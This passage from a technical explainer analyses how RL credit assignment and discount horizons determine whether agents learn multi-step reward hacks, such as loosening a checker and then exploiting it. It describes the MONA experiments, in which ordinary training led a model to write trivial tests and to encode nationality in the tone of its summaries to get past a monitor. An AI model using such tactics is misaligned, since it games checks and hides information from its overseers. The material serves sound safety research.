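Bootstrapping also lets a learner combine pieces of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some episodes of the five-step example begin with the checker already loose because an earlier user left it that way. In some episodes, the agent worked and submitted, for a return of 1. In others, it set up and submitted, for 0.9. In the rest, it found the checker loose and exploited it, for 2. It has never set up and exploited in the same episode.

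A Monte Carlo average gives "set up" a value of 0.9 and "work" a value of 1, so the agent would work. Q-learning, given enough updates on the same data, gives "exploit" with a loose checker a value of 2, and therefore gives "set up" a value of 1.9. The agent would then set up and exploit, a complete strategy that it had never tried.

The Monte Carlo learner can also learn the value of the setup, but it needs new experience. It learns from the third kind of episode to exploit whenever it finds the checker loose, so the next time it happens to set up, it will also exploit and get a return of 1.9. Q-learning can work out the value of the setup from old data alone.

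Cheikhi and Russo's *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) works out when sharing data between episodes helps. In their example, a shop shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. All versions lead to the same checkout page, which some visitors click through to, and a few of those buy. A Monte Carlo estimate for one version uses only the visitors who saw that version. TD learning multiplies that version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

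They prove that, with enough data, the ratio of TD's squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches a number that measures this overlap. For a starting state $s$, the number is a weighted average, over the later states the agent may reach, of the share of visits that came through $s$. If each version of the page sends equally many people to checkout, each version's share of checkout visits is one in a hundred. If no other starting point leads to the same later states, the average is 1 and the two methods have the same error. In a simulation with 120 time steps, TD's squared error in estimating the value of a state was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller, because the estimate for any state that both can reach cancels out.

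Choosing between "work" and "set up" is a comparison of that kind, but it gains little from the cancellation, which requires the two branches to meet. A setup matters only because it leaves a lasting difference, and in the five-step example the branches never meet before the end. The overlap would help only with a setup that many routes lead to, such as a checker that several different actions could loosen.

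Cheikhi and Russo also note that the benefit disappears if the state keeps a full record of the past, because then no two episodes share a state. This is usually the case for a language-model agent, whose state is all the text so far. Leaving out how the agent reached a state lets episodes share states again, but it introduces a bias if the history affects later reward, as it did for the critic that could not see the loosened checker.

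### Replay buffers and neural networks

A replay buffer stores past steps, each recorded as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the learner samples from it repeatedly. Q-learning can reuse old steps because they record how the environment responded, which does not change when the policy does. With enough replay, the agent can learn the whole strategy from a single lucky exploit. In the five-step example, it could perform the successful episode once and replay it 21 times to give "set up" a positive estimate, instead of performing it 21 times.

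Large problems need a neural network in place of a table, which weakens the guarantees. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, including those used as targets. Cheikhi and Russo note that researchers in the 1990s found examples in which TD estimates with function approximation grow without limit. They add that, where TD converges, the main guarantee allows a larger squared error than Monte Carlo reaches.

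The maximum in Q-learning also adds an upward error. If two actions are both worth 1, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 1.05. When errors like this repeat at every step back, an early action can look valuable because of a later payoff that does not exist. An agent that acts on the estimate will correct it when it receives the real reward, but an agent that learns only from stored data cannot.

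Neural networks also affect how well a method joins parts of different episodes, because they treat similar states alike even if no two episodes share one exactly. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using a small grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In one experiment, the agent trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which requires two of the practised moves. With one box, a deep Q-learning agent solved almost every training and test task, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test. With four boxes, Q-learning also fell to 0% on the test. The agents often dropped a box too early on the way to the goal quarter, which created an arrangement of boxes they had never seen in training.

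In another test, the agent trained on grids with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did almost as well as the TD methods. A larger network narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both families, and network size mattered more than the choice of family. The experiments used one simple type of grid and a reward only for finishing, so they do not show that a large language model would combine a setup with an exploit in this way. But they weaken the assumption that a model trained on whole-episode returns could never do so.

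### How delay slows each method

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a method of that name for delayed rewards, analysed how both families behave as the delay grows. Its theorem on TD learning assumes that every estimate starts at zero, that the only reward arrives at the end, and that the learning rate is below 1. The estimate for an action $i$ steps before the last one then stays at zero until $i$ episodes after the first rewarded episode, and its first update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. In the five-step example, $i$ is 4 and the update is the 0.00002 found above. Eligibility traces with $\lambda$ below 1 do not solve the problem, because the credit they carry back over $k$ steps shrinks as $(\gamma\lambda)^k$.

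From this they conclude that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. But the theorem gives only the size of the first update, and later updates are larger. If the agent keeps repeating one path with a fixed learning rate, the share of the final reward that has reached an action after $n$ episodes equals the chance of getting at least $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, where $k$ is the number of updates the reward has to pass through (5 for "set up"). Getting $k$ heads takes $k/\alpha$ tosses on average, so the number of episodes needed grows linearly with the delay, from about 50 in the example to about 410 with a delay of 40 steps.

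The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the delay if the learning rate falls as $1/i$ at the $i$-th update, a schedule that gives every past target equal weight. The expected number of heads then grows only logarithmically with $n$. It reaches 5 after 83 episodes but takes about 34,000 to reach 11, which is enough for a delay of 10 steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set aside the case of one repeated path and consider agents whose paths vary through chance or exploration. They infer the exponential count for these agents from the shrinking updates, without deriving it separately.

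Their theorem on variance in Monte Carlo learning assumes that a single state, at step $k$, has a random outcome and that the connections between states at successive steps are random. The outcome adds noise to the Monte Carlo estimate for every earlier state that can lead there. If each state has $c$ predecessors on average, the number of affected states at first grows roughly as $c^k$. Once nearly every state is affected, it grows only linearly, by the number of states at each step. With two predecessors each and no overlap, a random outcome ten steps in affects 2,047 states, counting its own. In the five-step example each state has one predecessor, so the number grows by only one per step. The theorem gives the number of states whose estimates get noisier, not the number of episodes needed to learn them.

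Arjona-Medina and colleagues also measured learning times on a task they call The Choice. The agent's first action determines whether it gets a bonus at the end of the episode. The agent then moves at random between states that add to or subtract from the final reward, by amounts that average zero. The researchers designed the task to expose the weakness of Monte Carlo learning, which struggles when random amounts hide the effect of the first action. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over 100 trials, of the number of episodes the agent needed to reliably choose the right first action. The paper's caption calls the task a grid world, but the accompanying text describes The Choice.

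| Delay (steps) | Monte Carlo (episodes) | Watkins's Q(λ) (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,921 ± 7,550 | 66,141 ± 1,455 |
| 20 | 22,911 ± 19,149 | 171,572 ± 2,436 |
| 30 | 41,922 ± 36,618 | 305,894 ± 2,928 |
| 40 | 56,945 ± 54,150 | 466,531 ± 3,515 |

Monte Carlo learned about six times faster than Q(λ) at a delay of 10 and eight times faster at 40, even though the task was meant to be hard for it. Monte Carlo's learning time varied enormously from trial to trial, while that of Q(λ) hardly varied. Neither method's learning time grew exponentially over this range. Exponential growth would multiply the learning time by the same factor for every ten extra steps of delay, but the factor for Q(λ) fell from 2.6 to 1.8 to 1.5.

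Another of their tasks, Trace-Back, is closer to a setup-then-exploit strategy. The agent has to move up and then right at the start, which gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Q(λ) needed about 14,700 episodes with a delay of 6 steps and 186,900 with a delay of 20, so learning time grew roughly with the square of the delay. They left Monte Carlo out of this comparison, saying it would solve the task very fast.

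### Monte Carlo and TD compared

| | Monte Carlo | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The full return reaches the setup in the first successful episode (+0.19 in the five-step example) | The reward moves back one step per episode with one-step updates in time order; "set up" turns positive in the 21st. Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ give +0.121 in the first |
| Effect of delay in The Choice | About 10,900 episodes at delay 10 and 56,900 at delay 40 | About 66,100 and 466,500 with Q(λ) |
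| Bias | None from estimates of later states | Biased while later estimates are wrong, and permanently if the state does not record the setup |
| Variance | High, because the return includes all the randomness up to the end of the episode | Lower, because the target includes only the randomness of the next reward and state |
| Joining of episodes | Not with a table of averages, but a neural network can sometimes do it by generalising | Yes, with Q-learning, if the episodes share a state; with a neural network it can fail on unfamiliar states |

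## How the horizon sets which strategies training rewards

The speed of credit assignment matters only if the training objective favours the setup. The arithmetic so far has mostly used $\gamma = 1$, which counts late rewards in full. Developers can shorten the horizon by discounting late rewards, excluding rewards after a certain number of steps from the return, or ending the episode earlier. With a short enough horizon, even a learner with perfect value estimates gains nothing from the setup.

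### The discount factor

In the five-step example, honest work has a return of $\gamma^4$, because its reward of 1 arrives four steps after the first choice. Setting up and then exploiting has a return of $-0.1 + 2\gamma^4$, which is higher only if

$$\gamma^4 > 0.1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.1^{1/4} \approx 0.56$$

The setup lowers reward immediately, so that loss is not discounted, while the extra reward from the exploit shrinks with every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the exploit is worth 0.025 and honest work 0.0625. If $k$ steps separate the setup from the exploit, the condition becomes $\gamma^k > 0.1$.

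| $\gamma$ | Longest gap at which the setup pays (steps) | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 1,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The last column is the effective horizon, the sum of all the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$. It is a rough scale, not a cutoff. If a setup lowers reward by $c$ and the exploit adds $g$ to what honest work would earn, the setup increases the discounted return for gaps of up to $\ln(g/c)/(-\ln\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 687 steps when $g$ is a thousand times $c$. A setup that loses no reward increases the return at any $\gamma$ above zero.

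These limits assume that the agent always exploits after a setup. If it does so with probability $p$, the condition in the five-step example becomes $p\gamma^4 > 0.1$, so $p$ must exceed 0.10 without discounting, 0.15 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.77 at $\gamma = 0.6$. Discounting therefore also raises how often a policy must already exploit after a setup before training favours the setup.

The discount applies once per step, so its effect depends on what counts as a step. For a language-model agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 82% of its weight. If each turn has 500 tokens and the discount applies to every token, the reward's weight is effectively zero.

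*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives an idea of realistic gaps between setup and exploit. Several attempts to exploit its checkers took 30 to 40 steps or more, though none earned reward. A setup that gives up a tenth of the later extra reward would lower the discounted return across a 30-step gap at $\gamma = 0.9$, but raise it across a 40-step gap at $\gamma = 0.95$.

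### Truncated returns and episode boundaries

A truncated return adds up only the next $M$ rewards and ignores the rest:

$$G_t^{(M)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{M-1} r_{t+M-1}$$

In the five-step example, the setup gets credit for the exploit only if $M$ is at least 5. With $M = 4$, "set up" has a return of −0.1 and "work" has a return of 0, however large the exploit's reward. Discounting has no such cutoff, so a large enough reward can still make the setup worthwhile. If the exploit's reward were 10 instead of 2, the setup would be worthwhile even at $\gamma = 0.5$. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the hard cutoff in their defence against multi-step reward hacking.

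The $n$-step return of temporal-difference learning also stops after a few rewards, but it then adds the estimated value of the state reached. If that estimate is higher when the checker is loose, the setup gets credit for the later exploit. Lowering $n$ therefore doesn't shorten the horizon, and truncation works only if the learner also drops the value estimate.

Ending the episode affects every action before the boundary the same way truncation does. Suppose a developer splits the five-step example into two episodes after step 2, and the checker stays loose in between. The rewards add up to the same total, but the update to "set up" now includes only the −0.1, which removes the incentive to loosen the checker. In the second episode the agent still learns to exploit a loose checker, so it can use the exploit if something else loosens the checker.

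Most language-model training uses none of these limits. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 because episodes have finite length. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single final reward for the whole trajectory, the horizon is the entire episode, so longer tasks have longer horizons.

Longer tasks also offer more to exploit. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents on tasks of different sizes. The largest reward-hacking gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose solution had over 25,000. But these runs varied the task, not the horizon used in training. *SpecBench* attributes the trend mainly to the parts of larger programs interacting in more ways.

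### Discounting and short attempts

When the only reward $R$ comes at the last step $T$, the return from step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$ (*SLEA-RL*, 2026), so a shorter successful attempt gets a higher return. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax", since each extra turn lowers the credit of every turn before it.

*GEM* (2025) shows the effect in a game where a 1.7-billion-parameter model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Smaller values of $\gamma$ moved the model towards about 5.6 turns, the number binary search takes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that discounted training gave shorter answers at the same accuracy on average. But it reported only discounted settings that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so the comparison leaves out discounts that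 lowered accuracy.

Shortening the horizon with a discount makes distant payoffs less attractive, but it also favors an exploit that passes the checker sooner than honest work. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. Suppose an honest attempt of 100 turns and an exploit of 40 turns both pass and earn a reward of 1 on the last turn. With $\gamma = 1$, their returns are equal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the first turn is 0.37 for the honest attempt and 0.68 for the exploit.

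*GEM* argues that GRPO is incompatible with this incentive, but the discounted reasoning experiments used GRPO. The two may be consistent because GRPO gives each rollout a single score. Developers can discount that score by the rollout's length, but they need a different method to give each turn its own discounted return.

### Which policies can be optimal

These thresholds come from one small environment. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a more general result about how the discount factor affects the range of possible strategies. They hold the states, the actions and the reward function $R(s,a)$ fixed and let the transition function $T$, which determines where each action leads, be anything. A policy belongs to the set $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$ if some transition function makes it optimal at discount factor $\gamma$.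 Their theorem makes three claims:

- At $\gamma = 0$ the set contains exactly one policy, provided that every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- If $\gamma \le \gamma' < 1$, every policy in $\Pi_{R,\gamma}$ is also in $\Pi_{R,\gamma'}$. The set can stay the same as $\gamma$ rises, but it never loses a member.
- For some $\gamma$ below 1 the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This requires that the best immediate reward is higher in some states than in others.

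The proof of the second claim uses a slower copy of an environment whose transition function makes a policy optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$. In the copy, the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise moves as before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, every policy's value in the copy is exactly ten times its value in the original at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and the same policy is optimal. A suitable probability of staying put exists for any pair of discount factors.

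For the third claim, Jiang and colleagues pick almost any policy and build an environment for it. An agent that follows the policy moves to the highest-reward state and stays there forever, while one that deviates gets stuck forever in a lower-reward state. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward, so the chosen policy is optimal.

A three-state example shows the growth. In the state "start", the agent can work for a reward of 0 or set up for a reward of −0.1. In "rich", the better action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In "poor", the better action gives 0 and the other gives −1. With two actions in each state, there are eight possible policies.

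| $\gamma$ | Policies that some transition function makes optimal |
|---|---|
| below 1/11 | One: take the action with the best immediate reward everywhere |
| from 1/11 to below 1/2 | Two: the agent may now also set up at the start, if that leads to "rich" |
| 1/2 and above | Four: the agent may also accept −1 in "poor", if that leads to "rich" |

The fixed reward function is essential because, as Jiang and colleagues note, every policy could be optimal at every $\gamma$ if the rewards could vary along with the transitions. Even a myopic agent would learn a long exploit if the reward function rewarded each step immediately.

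How quickly the set grows depends on the problem. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated this growth for problems with ten states and two actions by drawing random transition functions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. Their fitted curve, $11e^{\gamma} - 10$, rises gradually from one policy at $\gamma = 0$ to about 20 of the 1,024 possible policies at $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem guarantees at least 256 for some $\gamma$ near 1, but random draws rarely produce the contrived environments that its proof uses.

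### More strategies, good and bad

With $\gamma = 0$, a designer can find the optimal policy by reading the reward function, because the later effects of actions don't matter. With a longer horizon, the designer also has to know the environment's dynamics, including whether any action loosens the checker. The five-step example can have the same reward function whether "set up" loosens the checker or does nothing. A myopic agent would work honestly in either case, but an agent with $\gamma$ above 0.56 would set up if that loosened the checker.

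The theorem applies equally to exploits and useful preparation. Writing a test before the code, or reading the documentation before changing a program, also gives up some reward now for more later. A horizon too short for the exploit is too short for any preparation with the same initial loss, later reward and delay. The theorem assumes a finite set of states that the agent can revisit. Its proof does not carry over directly to a language-model agent whose state is the whole text so far, because that agent never returns to an earlier state.

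A longer horizon does not always favour the exploit in the same environment. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted return of that branch is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, so an agent takes it at intermediate discount factors and the left branch when $\gamma$ is very low or very high.

The same can happen with a punished exploit. Suppose the five-step example continues and, ten steps after the first choice, an audit takes back the reward of 2 that the exploit earned. Setting up and exploiting is the best strategy only for $\gamma$ between about 0.57 and 0.86. Below that range, the agent gives the exploit's reward too little weight to justify the setup. Above it, the agent gives the audit's penalty enough weight to make the strategy worse than the alternative. The theorem still holds because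 at a higher $\gamma$ the exploiting policy is optimal in some other environment, such as a slowed-down copy of this one.

David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in any single finite environment, some policy stays optimal at every discount factor above a certain level (cited in *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022). That level is about 0.56 in the original five-step example and 0.86 with the audit.

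### Why researchers discounted human reward heavily

Some agents learn from a person who watches them and presses a key to reward or punish their actions. Knox and Stone noticed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that every earlier algorithm of this kind had discounted future rewards more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. Most used $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9, and their own method, TAMER, used 0. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept about 13% of its weight.

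Knox and Stone's explanation is that people give too much praise. In their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. An agent can then often find a loop, such as walking in circles, that earns a little praise on every lap, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. They call this the "positive circuits" problem. At $\gamma = 1$, an endless loop has an infinite return, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a return of 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. This exploit needs no separate setup action because each step earns its own reward, but its advantage over reaching the goal still depends on the horizon.

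Knox and Stone tested the idea with reward models built from 19 people's feedback on a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. An agent trained on each model for 4,000 episodes. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance at $\gamma = 1$, as did 18 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Every agent collected more predicted human reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched at $\gamma = 1$ all moved in loops.

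The people in that test had trained agents that used $\gamma = 0$, and may have adapted their feedback to it. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents in a small maze at the same $\gamma$ that the agents used for learning. Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ was significant ($p = 0.0006$), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop had a positive total reward.

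Part of the problem came from the episode boundary, since an agent that reached the goal lost access to all later praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that making a simple task continuous reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and that agents could then learn well with a long horizon. The change altered which behaviour earned the most reward. But in harder tests, where the learner updated states near the agent more often than others, the excess of praise caused trouble even in continuous tasks.

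### What a longer horizon costs in noise

A longer horizon can make a strategy more rewarding but harder to learn, because the return includes more rewards unrelated to the action. Suppose the five-step example lasts 1,000 steps, and each step adds a random reward of +1 or −1 that the agent cannot influence. The agent always exploits after a setup and always submits after "work". The table gives how many episodes of each first action the agent would need, by the same two-standard-error test as before.

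| $\gamma$ | Advantage of "set up" over "work" | Standard deviation of the return | Episodes needed per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 1.2 | 7,586 (to learn not to set up) |
| 0.6 | +0.03 | 1.3 | 14,267 |
| 0.9 | +0.56 | 2.3 | 137 |
| 0.99 | +0.86 | 7.1 | 543 |
| 1 | +0.90 | 31.6 | 9,877 |

The exploit has its largest advantage at $\gamma = 1$, but the agent would learn it about 70 times faster at $\gamma = 0.9$. Shortening the horizon can therefore make an exploit easier to learn if its payoff still falls within the shorter horizon. This benefit comes from discounting later random rewards, so it disappears if the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

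Researchers often use a shorter horizon to keep training stable. Khetarpal and colleagues note that Atari game-playing agents usually train with a discount factor below 1, although their final scores are undiscounted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a deep Q-learning agent to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, and found that larger discount factors helped with long-term planning but made learning less stable. Jiang and colleagues show that an agent planning with an inaccurate model can also do better with a shorter horizon.

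In the language-model experiments of *ProCredit*, lengthening the horizon by raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1 increased task scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the two smaller models' trajectories were 9% and 20% shorter on average than those of models trained with GRPO. Because the scores measure task success, we cannot tell from them whether the longer horizon also led to more exploits.

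## Experiments that compare short and long optimisation horizons

To measure how the horizon affects exploits, researchers need an environment with a known exploit and two training runs that use the same reward and differ only in how far back they propagate it. Farquhar and colleagues built three such environments. Two use Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two-step episodes. The third is a small gridworld with episodes of up to 50 steps. In all three, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

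### One-step training with an overseer's approval

MONA updates each action as if $\gamma$ were 0, but adds a second reward to give the agent a reason to prepare for later steps. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this judgement immediately:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{a}\big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

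Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. In ordinary training, an agent learns to plan ahead because optimisation credits early actions for later rewards. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so the agent should learn only those long plans whose value the overseer can recognise.

In the five-step example, suppose the overseer expects an honest submission after either first action and gives both actions an approval of 1. "Work" then earns 0 + 1 = 1 and "set up" earns −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the agent learns to work. If it sets up anyway while exploring, it still learns at step 4 that exploiting a loose checker earns 2 and submitting earns 1. Under MONA, that discovery changes only the agent's behaviour at step 4, whereas under ordinary training it would also raise the return of "set up" and could make it the better first action.

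The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer listen to the agent's explanation, ask another model or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, but not wait to see the result.

To train a neural network with a short horizon, the researchers cut each trajectory into one-step episodes and ran the usual policy gradient on them. In the two language-model environments, they used the first step's reward as the approval signal and gave it to both the short-horizon and long-horizon agents, so the agents differed only in whether the second step's reward was used to train the first action. Rewarding every step does not shorten the horizon by itself, because ordinary training still adds up the rewards across steps.

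There are intermediate settings between MONA and ordinary training, which the paper calls $M$-step myopia. The agent optimises the next few rewards, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything later:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{t+M+1}, a_{t+M+1})\Big]$$

The sum in this formula contains $M+1$ rewards. The horizons given below count these rewards rather than $M$, because a horizon of 1 means MONA in the gridworld results. The gridworld code adds approval to the reward at every step, whereas the formula adds it once at the end.

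When the optimisation horizon is longer than one step, rewards outside an action's window can still affect that action indirectly. The agent's next action influences the rewards inside the first action's window, and its own window reaches one step further. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict but probably more benign than optimising over the whole episode.

### Which outcomes the agent has an incentive to control

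Theorem 3.1 in the paper formalises the argument about incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that, for a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

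In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and every reward counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the state its action produces. In the five-step example, it has no incentive at step 0 to affect what the checker does at step 4.

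The proof takes a few lines, and its conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate, including the assumption that no arrow runs from later outcomes into the approval. The theorem covers only the one-step case, and the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action deserves it. The theorem shows that training does not reward a setup for its later payoff, but it does not show that the agent will never perform one.

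### Test-driven development

In the first environment, the agent reads a programming problem in plain English, writes ten test cases for it and then writes the code. Its reward for the code is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 per character. A separate copy of Gemini rates the tests for validity and correctness but is not instructed to consider coverage. The reward for tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. The exploit is to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes them and does little else.

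Farquhar and colleagues assembled 1,149 problems, each with a separate set of ten to twenty tests, and kept 500 of the problems for evaluation. Gemini was already so well trained on this kind of problem that further training would not have improved it, so they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe the prompt affected its exploration in subtle ways. Without the prompt, ordinary training still taught the model the exploit. MONA did not, but it also taught the model nothing new.

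Across ten random seeds, ordinary training reached a higher observed return than MONA and a lower score on the held-out tests. The transcripts show how the gap developed:

- After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and the empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.
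- After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking strongly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The shortcut saved eight characters, which are worth 0.016 in reward.
- Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

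In a 2025 interview with co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out that MONA gives the agent no reason to avoid trivial tests, because a trivial but correct test scores as well as a thorough one under the rating instructions. Lindner replied that the model is not inclined to write trivial tests at the start and that one-step training does not push it towards them. He also suspects that the rater favours thorough tests even though its instructions mention only correctness. Lindner and his co-authors never ran a version that rewarded only correctness, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

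The experiment shows that ordinary training pushed the model towards trivial tests and MONA did not. Differences in exploration probably don't fully explain this, because both agents tried the strategy during training but only ordinary training reinforced it.

### Loan applications

The second environment tests whether an agent can learn to pass itself hidden information. In the first step, the agent summarises a loan application. In the second, it sees only its own summary and decides whether to accept or reject the application. A monitor, another copy of Gemini, rates the summary from 0 to 10 for mentioning or hinting at nationality, and the agent loses up to 1 point of reward depending on the rating.

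The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be useful. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. They made every applicant with a final label of "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. An agent earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label and −1 otherwise. Deciding by income and expenses is right 70% of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the best an agent can do without nationality.

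Over five seeds, MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary training came close to a perfect score. Both agents' monitor penalties stayed below 0.002. To check whether nationality was the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the original labels. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The ordinary agent hid the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but that she had very little disposable income when she was English. Late in training, the agent sometimes made a fairly good application look worse by emphasising missing information, such as a credit history.

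#### One step or two?

A hidden signal of this kind in the summary might sway any reader, in which case only the first step has to change, or it might be a private code, which requires the writer and the reader to change together. To tell these apart, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini that had not been trained on the task. They subtracted the frozen model's reward from the agent's and divided by the agent's reward. The result, which they call the learned decision advantage, is the share of the agent's reward that is lost when the frozen model makes the decision instead.

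With ordinary training, the advantage started low and rose gradually. The researchers conclude that the agent first learned to write summaries that swayed an untrained reader, and later found a better strategy that depended on its own trained reading and somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance.

A high advantage alone does not show coordination. MONA's advantage was also about 50%, even though its agent used no hidden signal, because the agent wrote neutral summaries and then learned the right decision rule for them. The stronger evidence of coordination is that the ordinary agent's advantage rose during training while its decisions depended on nationality.

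Even the early version of the hack needs an optimisation horizon of two steps, because the summary has to be credited with the reward for the decision. MONA therefore removes the incentive for both versions.

#### What the monitor contributed

Farquhar and colleagues initially described the result as reinforcement learning teaching an agent to get past an active monitor. A later version of the paper revises this because, in one run, they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned up to 1 point for mentioning nationality. Even so, the ordinary agent did not mention nationality and encoded it in the tone.

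They think the model already avoided mentioning an applicant's nationality before this training began, and that this habit limited its exploration. The agent missed an easy immediate reward because it hardly ever tried the action that would have earned it. The reward for the decision gave the agent an incentive to use nationality, but the way it concealed that information came largely from its starting behaviour, not from the penalty.

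Filan also asked why the MONA agent didn't end up using nationality by accident. Its summaries might vary slightly with nationality by chance, and training would reward the decision step for using that variation. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak to find this signal, and that stronger optimisation might find it. Nationality is also a single bit, Welsh or English, which is much easier to leak by accident than a complicated message. MONA's clean result here may therefore depend partly on how long and how hard the researchers trained the agent.

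### Camera Dropbox: sweeping the horizon

The two language-model environments compare a horizon of one step with a horizon of two. The third environment, Camera Dropbox, tests horizons from 1 to 50 and is based on a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid containing two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole.

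The reward for the second box offsets 100 steps of penalty, and no episode lasts longer than 50 steps. An agent that optimises the whole episode will therefore prefer the exploit wherever it can complete it.

The grid is small enough that Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best behaviour using value iteration, which works backwards one step at a time from the last reward. Stopping after $M$ rounds gives the best behaviour for a horizon of $M$. This removes luck and exploration from the comparison, so it isolates the effect of the horizon better than the language-model experiments do. They based the approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in exactly one box and, in some runs, added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

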